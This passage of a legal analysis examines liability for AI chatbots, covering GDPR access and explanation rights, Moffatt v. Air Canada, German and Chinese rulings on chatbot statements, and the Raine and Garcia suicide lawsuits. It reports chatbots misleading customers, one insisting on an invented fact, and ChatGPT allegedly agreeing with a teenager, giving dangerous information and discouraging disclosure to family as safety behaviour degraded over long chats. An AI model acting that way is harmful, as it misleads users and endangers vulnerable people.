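In the leading case on explanations, a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as a poor risk. The data-protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order in court, claiming that the logic was a trade secret, and lost in 2019. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, the city of Vienna decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already told her enough, although it had given her no more information since the judgment.

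The Vienna court that heard CK's next challenge saw clear signs that the company's information was wrong. The company had given her a score that showed very good credit, while the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. A court-appointed expert thought she needed her input data, the mathematical formula, the value for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores that the same rule had produced over the surrounding year, so that she could check the answer.

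In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this duty, because most people could not understand them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

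Such an explanation would suit Ana, who wants to know whether the agent would have offered her the same plan if she had not mentioned a move. But the ruling concerns Article 22 decisions, and the provider will deny that it made one. The words "at least in those cases" in Article 15(1)(h) leave some room to argue for explanations in other cases, though the Court did not extend the right that far. Ana has a stronger claim to an explanation of the automated €324 charge, but it would only tell her that the charge was calculated as 18 months at €18 a month.

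The ruling's section on trade secrets may help more people. EU law protects information as a trade secret if the information is secret, its secrecy gives it commercial value, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A provider's sales instructions may qualify, but the messages it sent Ana can hardly be secret from her. The Court held that a company that withholds information to protect a trade secret or other people's data must give that information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides what the person may see. It rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

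The Court relied partly on its earlier judgment about copies, in which it held that trade secrets don't justify refusing all information. Ana could therefore ask an authority to examine a disputed line in the instructions even if nobody owes her an explanation, though the authority might agree with the provider.

### Correcting false statements

Under Article 16, a person can require an organisation to correct inaccurate personal data about her and to complete incomplete data, for example by adding her own statement. Article 5's accuracy principle also requires organisations to take reasonable steps to correct or erase inaccurate data without waiting for a request.

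These rules work best on the operator's records about the person. If the agent recorded that Ana "has no plans to move", she can have that corrected. The customer whose account the agent closed by mistake can do the same if it recorded that she had asked to leave. The correction won't reopen the account, but it removes the stated reason for closing it.

A transcript is harder to call inaccurate. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that a trainee accountant's exam answers were his personal data, but that he could not use the right to rectification to correct the wrong ones, because the answers were meant to show what he knew on the day. A chat log records what the customer and the agent wrote, so a log that contains a false answer is still accurate. This also protects the customer, because a log that the provider could edit afterwards would be poor evidence.

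Article 16 covers only statements that relate to the person who complains. If a chatbot misstates a tax rule, the user can't demand a correction under Article 16, because the rule is not her personal data. If it writes "you don't need to file a return", the sentence is arguably an assessment of her, and she could ask the operator to correct it in the agent's stored memory so that later chats don't repeat it. She would still owe the penalty for not filing. The GDPR allows compensation for damage caused by a breach of its rules, but bad tax advice is not obviously such a breach.

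Even a simple factual error about a named person can be hard to remove from a language model. In 2024 the privacy organisation noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block information about him but could not correct the date.

### When the operator deletes the log

A person can get a copy only of data that the organisation still has. The GDPR sets no minimum period for keeping a chat, and its storage-limitation principle bars organisations from keeping data in identifiable form for longer than they need. Deleting chats after 30 days is good privacy practice for most customers, but Ana discovers the exit fee after six months, when a provider with that policy would already have deleted her chat.

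The provider would still have the contract, the terms, her acceptance and her bills, because it needs them to run the account. It might also have a short summary of the chat. But turns 3 and 5 would be gone, and the surviving documents would show that she accepted terms that included a fee. Her best evidence might then be a copy she had saved herself, like the screenshot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*.

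Under Article 18, Ana can require a company to keep her data when it no longer needs them but she needs them for a legal claim. But her request has to arrive before the company deletes the data, and she has no reason to send one until she knows that something went wrong. A provider that sells 24-month contracts could solve this by keeping the sales chat for as long as a dispute is likely. It could fairly argue that the GDPR allows this, since it may need the chat to defend itself.

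The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and the companies that supply or use them must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. An agent that sells broadband isn't high-risk. Even for high-risk systems, the logs are meant to help companies and authorities identify risks and monitor the system, so a log could comply without containing every message. The Act also gives the customer no right to read the log, so she would still have to rely on Article 15. The Commission has proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, including these duties.

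### Requests that the operator considers abusive

Article 12(5) currently allows an organisation to refuse a request, or charge a reasonable fee, if the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), a press release, describes a man in Austria who subscribed to the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a German optician, and asked for his data 13 days later. The optician refused, citing reports that he did this systematically to claim compensation, and the man demanded at least €1,000. The Court held that even a first request can be excessive if the company proves that the person made it only to create the conditions for a compensation claim.

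Requesting a copy to look for evidence is not abusive in this sense. In a 2023 case about dental records, the Court held that a patient was entitled to a free first copy even though they wanted it for a possible claim against the dentist.

The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would make access to the conversation less secure by letting companies refuse or charge for requests when people abuse the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A company would need only reasonable grounds to believe that a request was excessive, and overly broad requests would also count as excessive. EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* objects that companies could refuse a request because it was not exclusively about data protection, which would weaken an important means of uncovering discrimination and unlawful profiling.

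*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the amendments to four past workplace cases. In one, six Uber drivers had used access requests to find out how the company's systems affected their work, including how it matched them with passengers and set prices. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld claims by drivers against Uber and its competitor Ola, and ordered both companies to disclose data and information about certain automated decisions. Ponce Del Castillo and le Bonniec argue that under the new rules a company could resist such requests by claiming that the drivers were gathering evidence for an employment dispute. The case shows how useful access can be in a dispute, but their argument is a prediction about how judges would apply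 the new wording.

Ana's purpose is a contract dispute, so a company that wanted to delay her could rely on the proposal's wording. She might then have to sue for the transcript before she could judge whether her main claim was worth bringing. A defender of the proposal can reply that the person must still abuse the right, and that the Commission's examples all involve bad faith, such as offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. The EU's data-protection authorities took a middle position in a joint opinion. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they welcomed a clearer rule on abuse but wanted to link it to abusive intention, because the GDPR also protects other fundamental rights.

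The governments moved in that direction. Their June draft, the Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), appears to replace the reference to other purposes with an abusive intention that the company can demonstrate, which is much better for Ana. But the draft also seems to add an example of abuse, a request made with the intention "to adversely affect a judicial procedure", which a company already in court with a customer might try to use. The governments may have changed this wording in their final mandate. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament's position in February.

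### Ana's request

Ana should write to the provider as soon as she sees the €324 charge, and begin by asking it not to delete the chat. She gives the date of the conversation and her customer number, and asks for:

- the whole transcript, with times
- any profile, note or stored memory about her, including estimates of how long she would stay
- the agent's tool calls about her account and their results, including the plans it could have offered her
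- any system instructions that mention her or use her data
- the period for which the provider keeps each of these
- whether it made an automated decision about her, and the logic if it did

This is more useful than a request for "everything", which the provider could answer with a long file of bills. She doesn't have to give a reason. The provider must reply without undue delay and within one month, although it can take two more months over a complex request if it tells her within the first month. She may not get a reply until nine months after the chat.

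She will probably receive her account details, the contract and, if the provider still has it, the transcript. The provider will probably also tell her that it made no automated decision and that its instructions are confidential. SCHUFA, CRIF and Dun & Bradstreet all gave incomplete answers at first, but these cases can't show how companies usually behave, because people rarely sue over a complete answer.

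With the transcript, Ana can prove that she mentioned a move and that the agent never stated the fee in the chat. If the reply contains no profile, she won't know whether the provider had one and left it out. She can complain to the data-protection authority, which can demand all the information it needs from the provider. Going to court could take much longer, and Ana is only trying to recover €276. The man who wrote to CRIF in December 2018 waited more than four years for the Court of Justice to define what counts as a copy.

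## Moffatt v. Air Canada: compensation for a chatbot's wrong answer

Small-claims tribunals handle sums like Ana's €276. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), one such tribunal, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, ordered the airline to compensate Jake Moffatt, a customer who had relied on a wrong answer from its website's chatbot. Moffatt had no lawyer and paid $125 in fees (all amounts in this case are in Canadian dollars). The tribunal decided the dispute on written evidence, without an oral hearing.

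Moffatt complained that the airline had given out false information. Customers could sue companies over false information long before chatbots existed, so Moffatt's claim, unlike one under Article 22, did not depend on an automated decision.

### The chatbot's answer

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced fare by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the website. According to that page, the policy did not cover requests made after travel was complete.

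Moffatt also phoned Air Canada that day. Moffatt said an employee estimated the reduced fare at about $380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee mentioned applying afterwards. Moffatt paid $794.98 for the flight to Toronto and, five days later, $845.38 for the flight home.

Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November, well within the 90 days, and was still exchanging emails with the airline in February 2023. After Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, an Air Canada representative admitted that it contained "misleading words" and pointed out the link. The representative also noted the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot, but Moffatt got no refund.

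### How Moffatt proved the claim

Moffatt had not named a legal basis for the claim. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided it, treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong in which someone carelessly makes a false or misleading statement and another person suffers a loss by relying on it. Moffatt had to show that each of its five elements was more likely than not to be met.

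| What the claimant must prove | Why Moffatt succeeded |
|---|---|
| The company owed the claimant a duty of care | Air Canada was a service provider and Moffatt its customer |
| Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The chatbot's reply conflicted with the airline's policy |
| It made the statement negligently | The airline did not take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
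| The claimant reasonably relied on the statement | Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt paid more than the bereavement fare |

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The tribunal said the chatbot was just part of the website, and Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. Lawyers use the term attribution when the law treats an agent's statements as the operator's own. Without attribution, Moffatt would have had nobody to claim from, since a chatbot has no money and can't be a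 defendant.

The airline also pointed out that the correct information was on its website, on a page the chatbot had linked to. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, or trust the linked page more than the chatbot. This reasoning is persuasive on these facts, because the chatbot had given Moffatt a procedure with a form and a deadline, and someone who has just read that has little reason to open a link to check it.

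The finding of negligence has less support. Air Canada didn't say what kind of chatbot it used, and the tribunal's reasons mention no evidence of how the airline had tested it. The tribunal seems to have inferred carelessness from the wrong answer and the lack of a good excuse. A company that could document thorough testing would have a better defence, because even a careful operator can't prevent every error a language model makes.

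### Missing evidence and the award

Air Canada relied on its tariff, the document that contains its contract terms, but did not give the tribunal the relevant part. The tribunal held that a company can't prove a contractual defence merely by saying what its contract contains.

The airline also gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. The tribunal drew an adverse inference, meaning it assumed that Air Canada left out this evidence because it would not support the airline's case. An adjudicator may do this when a party does not sufficiently explain why evidence is missing. Air Canada was in the best position to know its own fares, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure of $380.

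Moffatt had claimed $880, but the tribunal added taxes and charges to the reduced fare and awarded $650.88 in damages. It made two $10 errors, so the components it lists actually give a difference of $670.88. With $36.14 in interest and the $125 in fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02.

The adverse inference only confirmed a figure that Moffatt already had from the phone call. The tribunal had the screenshot of what the chatbot wrote, so it did not need an inference to establish that. The case therefore only weakly supports the idea that a customer with no evidence can win because the company produces none. Air Canada's defence may also have been unusually poor. An employee represented the airline, and the law professor Daly (2024) noted in an email discussion of the case that parties before this tribunal generally may not use lawyers.

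### Whose words are an AI's words?

The ruling came from a small-claims tribunal, so it binds no other court. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with the problem "only rather superficially analyzed", though he expected many similar cases. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), describes it as an incremental step from existing law on pre-programmed tools. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, think its reasoning could plausibly persuade South African courts, which had no reported chatbot case by October 2026.

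German judges have since heard more developed versions of Air Canada's argument. In the closest case, the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued a cosmetic treatment company whose directors appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". In April 2025, the chatbot on the company's website answered three questions about their qualifications by calling both of them medical specialists, using a different title each time, and then offered an appointment. Neither was a specialist, and two of the three titles did not exist. On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held that the answers were the company's own commercial conduct.

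The company had argued that its chatbot worked autonomously, that nobody could tell what had caused a particular answer, and that the website texts it drew on were correct. The court replied that the company had chosen to use the chatbot and had set its limits. After the association complained, the company had stopped the false answers by adding a new instruction and a filter for the German word for "specialist", which the judges took as proof that the company had enough control over the chatbot. They also rejected the argument that consumers know chatbots make mistakes. The court thought that many people trust a computer's answer more than a human's, and that the company probably wouldn't have installed a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust it.

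The Hamm court ordered the company to stop making the claims or face fines of up to €250,000, and to pay the association €260 for its warning letter. Patients did not have to show reliance or a loss, and they received no compensation. The judges left open whether the result would differ if a user had provoked the false answer with leading questions, which would matter in a long conversation where the user's messages steer the agent. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats Hamm and *Moffatt* as early signs that judges will apply the same standards to chatbots as to fixed web pages. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the Hamm ruling was not yet final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

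On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), applied similar reasoning to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. Google's search box had suggested searching for a publisher's name with the German word for "scam". That search produced an overview that began with "yes" and described dubious business practices. The overview linked the publisher and a related company to firms they had no connection with, and none of the web pages it cited made that link.

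German courts normally hold a search engine liable for other people's pages only after someone reports an obvious violation. But the Munich court held that the overviews were Google's own statements, because they had their own wording and structure, they contained claims found in none of the sources, and only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. The court also worried that the publishers would otherwise be unprotected, since they couldn't sue the owners of the cited websites over claims those owners had never made.

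Google argued that users can follow the links and know they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The court applied a principle from press law that a newspaper is liable for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if the reader could have read the article inside. The same holds for a self-contained overview with no warning that it might be unreliable. The ruling is an interim injunction, not an award of compensation. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal.

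Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) describes German courts as converging on this view and also cites 2025 rulings from Frankfurt and Hamburg. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), the Frankfurt court accepted liability for AI Overviews in principle but dismissed the case because the overview was not false.

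The courts may agree less than "convergence" suggests. Four days after the Munich ruling, LG Berlin II (2026) refused to order a search company to stop listing cheap imitations of branded perfumes in its AI summaries. It held that the company neither steered the content of the summaries nor gave the impression that they were part of its own commercial communication. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* describes this as the opposite conclusion to Munich's. Both rulings could stand, because the Berlin court had to decide who uses a trademark and the Munich court who makes a statement. But the two courts disagree about how much control the company has over the text. Their disagreement hardly affects a broadband provider whose agent sells the provider's own plans, because the agent's messages are the provider's own commercial communication on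 either view.

A Chinese ruling limits attribution in another way. A user named Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus and, when he objected, insisted that it existed. It also promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for almost 10,000 yuan. Sixth Tone reports that the court dismissed the claim because an AI can't make legally binding expressions of intent and the developer had not authorised it to make them on the company's behalf. Liang would have had to show that the developer was at fault and that he had suffered concrete damage, according to CADE Project's *Chinese court rules AI developer not automatically liable for hallucination errors*. Neither side appealed, and the judgment is final, according to Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*.

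The Hangzhou ruling is compatible with *Moffatt*. The Canadian tribunal awarded damages because Air Canada gave careless information about its own fares and a customer spent money relying on it. It did not hold the airline to a promise by its chatbot. A company can be liable for careless information without having to pay whatever sum its chatbot offers.

### Changing one fact at a time

Moffatt could point to one false statement, show with a screenshot that the chatbot had made it, and calculate the resulting financial loss. Small changes to these facts would have made the claim much harder to win.

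Without the screenshot, Moffatt might not have been able to prove the second element. Air Canada's formal response denied every allegation, and its own web page would have suggested that Moffatt had misread or misremembered the reply. Moffatt's word would still have counted as evidence, as it did for the phone call, and the tribunal might have drawn an adverse inference if the airline had kept the chat log and withheld it. But a routine deletion policy could sufficiently explain a missing log. A customer also cannot reliably recover the evidence by asking the question again. LG Berlin II noted that the search company's AI writes a new text for every query, so its answers can't be reliably reproduced. In Munich, Google disputed that the overviews had ever appeared, and the publishers proved that they had with emails with copies attached and a printout of a results page.

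If Moffatt had found out about the policy before buying a ticket, the claim would have failed on the fifth element, because the false belief would have caused no loss. A person who loses only time when an agent misunderstands them for an afternoon would fail on the same element. Someone who pays a penalty after a chatbot misstates a tax rule has a loss, and perhaps a single false sentence to point to, but is more likely to have trouble with the first element, a duty of care. Air Canada owed Moffatt that duty because it was selling them a service. It's less clear what the operator of a free, general chatbot owes each user on every subject.

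Suppose the chatbot had never mentioned the 90 days. Over ten turns, it might have written that Air Canada tries to make things easier for grieving families, that many customers deal with paperwork later, and that the website has a refund form. Moffatt could have formed the same false belief. The tribunal's test doesn't require a misleading statement to fit into one sentence, and an adjudicator could fairly read the ten turns together. But the airline could reply that each remark was true and that Moffatt had inferred the rest.

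The second element would then be the most likely to fail. The Munich publishers lost on one claim for a similar reason, because it appeared in neither overview. PPC Land reports that the court would prohibit something readers could only infer only if the text made the inference inevitable. That test comes from disputes about reputation, in which courts also have to protect free speech, so a misled customer might do better. The other elements would also be harder to prove. An airline that tests its chatbot one answer at a time would find nothing wrong with any of the ten, so it would be harder to show that the airline was careless. The airline could also argue that a reasonable customer would have used one of those ten chances to ask directly whether they could apply after the flight.

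In the hardest version for Moffatt, the chatbot truthfully says that reduced fares exist and links to the policy, but leaves out that customers must apply before they travel. Moffatt would probably fail to prove the second element, because the chatbot said nothing false and common-law courts don't generally treat silence as a misrepresentation. The case would be closer if the chatbot had also offered the refund form, because a form for refunds suggests that people can apply after they have paid.

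### Ana's claim

Ana's conversation combines the last two versions. Negligent misrepresentation is a common-law claim, so among the countries that use the euro, it would be available in Ireland, for example, but most of the others have different rules. If Ana can bring the claim, the first element is easy to establish. The provider was selling her a service, and after *Moffatt* and Hamm it would struggle to argue that the agent's messages were not its own.

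The second element depends on the word "flexible" in turn 5, which was true of the plan's speed. Silence is not usually enough, but courts can treat a half-truth as a misrepresentation. A half-truth is literally true but misleads because of what the speaker leaves out. In the English case *Dimmock v Hallett* (1866), the seller of an estate described farms as let without mentioning that the tenants had given notice to leave, and the court allowed the buyer to withdraw. The seller had also described some land as "fertile and improvable" when part of it was useless, but the court regarded that as mere sales talk.

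"Flexible" could fall on either side of that line. In a general advertisement it would be sales talk, but Ana read it two turns after telling the agent that she might move, so she could reasonably take it as a response. In that setting it resembles the description of the farms, because it was true in one respect and left out the fact that mattered to her. The tribunal's test in *Moffatt* also covers statements that are "misleading" without being untrue. The chatbot's reply in that case was plainly wrong, so the tribunal didn't have to decide how far "misleading" extends. Ana can therefore use the wording of the test, but the case has no example similar to hers.

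Ana may find negligence easier to prove. The Hamm court thought that a careful company would have expected patients to ask about its doctors' qualifications and prepared its chatbot for the question. Broadband customers often move house, so a provider could also be expected to make its agent mention an exit fee when a customer brings up a move. If a separate sales program made the offer without receiving turn 3, attribution helps Ana only in part, because these rulings cover what a company's agent tells customers and don't attribute to the company everything it has been told by them. She would have to argue that it was careless to design the system that way.

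The link in turn 9 weakens Ana's claim more than the link to the bereavement page weakened Moffatt's. Air Canada's chatbot had contradicted the linked page, whereas Ana's agent wrote nothing about exit fees that the terms could contradict. The terms were also the contract she was about to accept, and customers are normally expected to give those some attention. Air Canada lost its contractual defence because it failed to produce the document, a mistake Ana's provider is unlikely to repeat. Ana can partly answer this with the Munich court's comparison with headlines, but "flexible" is a much less complete statement about leaving the contract than the overview was about the publisher.

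Finally, Ana has to show that she would have acted differently if she had known about the fee. Damages would put her where she would have been without the misleading statement, so she gets her €276 if she would have kept her old plan and nothing if she would have accepted the new one anyway. The tribunal believed Moffatt's statement that they would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare, because Moffatt had looked into the reduced fares beforehand and pursued the refund afterwards. Ana's behaviour is more ambiguous. She brought up the possible move herself, but she had opened the chat to find a cheaper plan, and the new plan was a reasonable risk if she expected to stay.

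## Raine v. OpenAI and Garcia v. Character Technologies: lawsuits over months of conversation

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind Character.AI, an app in which people talk with AI characters. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after using ChatGPT for about seven months. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued its developer, OpenAI. The parents in both cases blame an attachment that their sons formed over months of chatting, whereas Moffatt could show the tribunal the one wrong reply. The Raines also object to many individual replies.

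No court has found that either chatbot caused a death. Most of what the public knows about the conversations comes from the families' allegations and the companies' answers to them.

### Where the two cases stand

In October 2024, Garcia filed a federal lawsuit against Character Technologies, its founders and Google, which had close ties to the company. A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that she had settled with all of them. Duffy reported for CNN that the defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. That period ended in April without a trial. The court documents did not disclose the terms (Jamaica Gleaner, *Google and chatbot maker Character to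 settle lawsuit*, 2026).

The Raines sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. In November, two legal organisations filed seven more suits against the company and asked for coordination, which puts similar cases under one judge. OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. *Order Re* (Superior Court of California, 2026) granted the request on 3 February, covering twelve suits and pausing them all until a new judge took over. The Raines may have objected because a pause would delay their suit, which was the oldest.

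By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The Raines' case had not gone to trial and apparently had no trial date.

### Suing over the product

A design-defect claim alleges that the company's design made a product dangerous. A failure-to-warn claim alleges that the company didn't tell people about a danger they could not be expected to recognise. Either claim can rest on negligence or on strict liability, which doesn't require carelessness. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* makes both claims on both grounds, and adds claims for wrongful death and unfair business practices.

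The Raines attack several parts of ChatGPT's design: memory that was on by default and stored personal details, language that imitated human empathy, a tendency to agree with whatever Adam wrote, and repeated invitations to continue. They trace some of this to OpenAI's written rules for its models. Until May 2024, OpenAI required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. It then instructed ChatGPT to encourage people to seek support and to offer crisis resources, but also not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and put them under a heading about taking extra care, while still forbidding the model to encourage self-harm.

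None of these claims requires a decision about Adam. The alleged wrong is that OpenAI released a product with this design, before he typed his first message. This avoids the question of whether permissible messages can add up to a wrong, because the wrong is a single choice by the company, and only the harm it caused is spread over many turns of conversation. It also fits the version of Ana's case in which the sales program never receives her remark about moving.

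California has two tests for a design defect. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, the plaintiff must first prove that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Shifting the burden this way helps a family that has little access to the company's internal information.

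Strict liability, however, applies only to products, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically treated software as a service. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service too. The product requirement could therefore exclude as many claims here as the "decision" requirement does under Article 22. The Raines can fall back on negligence, which also applies to services. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, that verdict will probably matter for thousands of similar suits.

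### The May 2025 order in Garcia

Judge Anne Conway gave the first important ruling on these questions on 21 May 2025, when she let most of Garcia's suit continue after Character Technologies and Google asked her to dismiss it. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. Conway therefore did not decide whether Garcia's son had become addicted to the app and fallen in love with one of its characters, as Garcia alleged.

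The judge treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks and of tools for reporting problems. She did not treat it as a product to the extent that the claims arose from ideas or expressions in the app.

The companies had also argued that the First Amendment barred the suit, comparing talking to the characters with talking to video game characters (Akin Gump, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, 2025). Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage". But she let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive speech, as the Free Speech Center reported, so the First Amendment argument could have returned later in the case.

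Conway allowed the failure-to-warn claim because Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers. Conway also allowed claims against Google as a component supplier, but dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thinks there is no real line between the app and its expressions, because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what it does. He also finds it obvious that words strung together are speech, and doubts that a court could force a company to check users' ages. The Supreme Court weakened this last point a month later when it upheld a Texas age-check law for pornographic websites.

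Goldman's first objection is stronger for some defects than for others. An age check would have kept a 14-year-old out whatever the characters wrote, so a jury could assess its absence without reading any messages. But a tendency to agree with the user exists only in the chatbot's words. The Raines rely heavily on that kind of defect, and a judge who adopted Conway's distinction would have to decide whether "too agreeable" describes the app or its expressions. Harm that builds up over a conversation will often raise this problem.

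Garcia's case did not resolve the issue. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page by the free-speech group FIRE that criticises the order, explains that a company has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a suit. The settlement then ended the case, leaving a provisional ruling by one trial judge that does not bind the California court.

### What the parties find in the log

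The Raines searched Adam's devices after his death and found the chats. Their complaint describes him using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and confiding in it by late autumn. It then analyzes the full set of chats as data.

| Allegation | What it may show | Why it is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times | ChatGPT kept the subject going | ChatGPT's count may include messages that urged him to get help |
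| OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence | OpenAI had warning signs | 196 of the flags had a confidence of 50% or less |
| Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to over 20 in April | The danger was growing visibly | He may have been getting worse for other reasons |
| His daily use rose from under an hour in December to nearly four hours in March | He was becoming dependent | Distress can cause heavy use as well as result from it |
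| His last image scored 0% for self-harm risk | The software ignored months of context | The image tool may simply have made an error |

The flags are useful evidence because they bear on what OpenAI could have known and don't depend on a grieving family's reading of the messages. The Raines also allege that OpenAI had technology to examine patterns across whole chat sessions but never used it to stop a conversation with Adam, even though ChatGPT automatically refused requests for copyrighted text. It is less clear whether the scores come from OpenAI's records at the time or from running its moderation software on the chats afterwards. Only records from the time would prove that the company had the warning while Adam was alive.

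In a related allegation about testing, the Raines cite OpenAI's own figures for GPT-4o, the model Adam used. It handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly in 100% of cases when tested with one harmful question at a time, but in only 73.5% when tested over several turns. The second test may have been harder in other ways, so the length of the conversation might not explain the whole gap. But on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". Its example was a chatbot that first points to a suicide hotline and, many messages later, gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

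Another of the coordinated suits relies on the log to show a subtler pattern. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026, said in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions. Eudaimonia is an ancient Greek term for a life well lived, and no reviewer would object to it in a chat about philosophy. The Habibs claim that a long series of such exchanges drew their son towards a dark view of life. The word count can show that the chats kept returning to a theme, but not whether the theme harmed him.

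Like the plaintiffs, OpenAI wants the court to look at the whole chat log rather than a few selected messages. In November 2025 it argued that a "full reading" of Adam's chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

### The companies' defences

OpenAI's answer to the complaint relied partly on its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's consent, prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safeguards, and limited the company's liability. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT exactly as OpenAI had programmed it to work. The defence seems weak if OpenAI knew that teenagers used the product, and the Raines allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded Adam's age. A rule against discussing self-harm is also odd to enforce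 against someone in crisis when OpenAI's own rules required the model to keep such conversations going. The terms may still matter for the claim that Adam deliberately evaded the safeguards, because a jury could blame a user more for that than for what he asked about.

The safety messages are a better defence. OpenAI counts more than 100 occasions on which ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources or people he trusted. In its answer to the complaint, quoted by the think tank AEI, OpenAI adds that the model repeatedly refused to respond to many of his queries about self-harm. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT also gave him dangerous information and discouraged him from letting his family see his distress. These accounts can both be true of the same log. Fortune (2025) summarised the allegations as ChatGPT sometimes providing crisis resources but often failing to do so.

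OpenAI also points to other causes. Adam had told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. The Raines can reply that a company should expect some users to be vulnerable, and that Adam's disclosures gave OpenAI more reason to act.

Character Technologies made the fullest version of the speech defence. In its motion to dismiss, described by AEI, the company argued that courts have consistently rejected claims against media companies over speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide, and that the changes Garcia wanted would deprive other users of speech they have a right to receive. Garcia answered that the First Amendment does not protect speech that furthers harmful conduct. She added that age checks and filters for obscene material are not speech, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. Courts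 are still hearing the speech defence. In a federal case about a shooting at Florida State University, a widow has had to argue that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

### Causation when some messages helped

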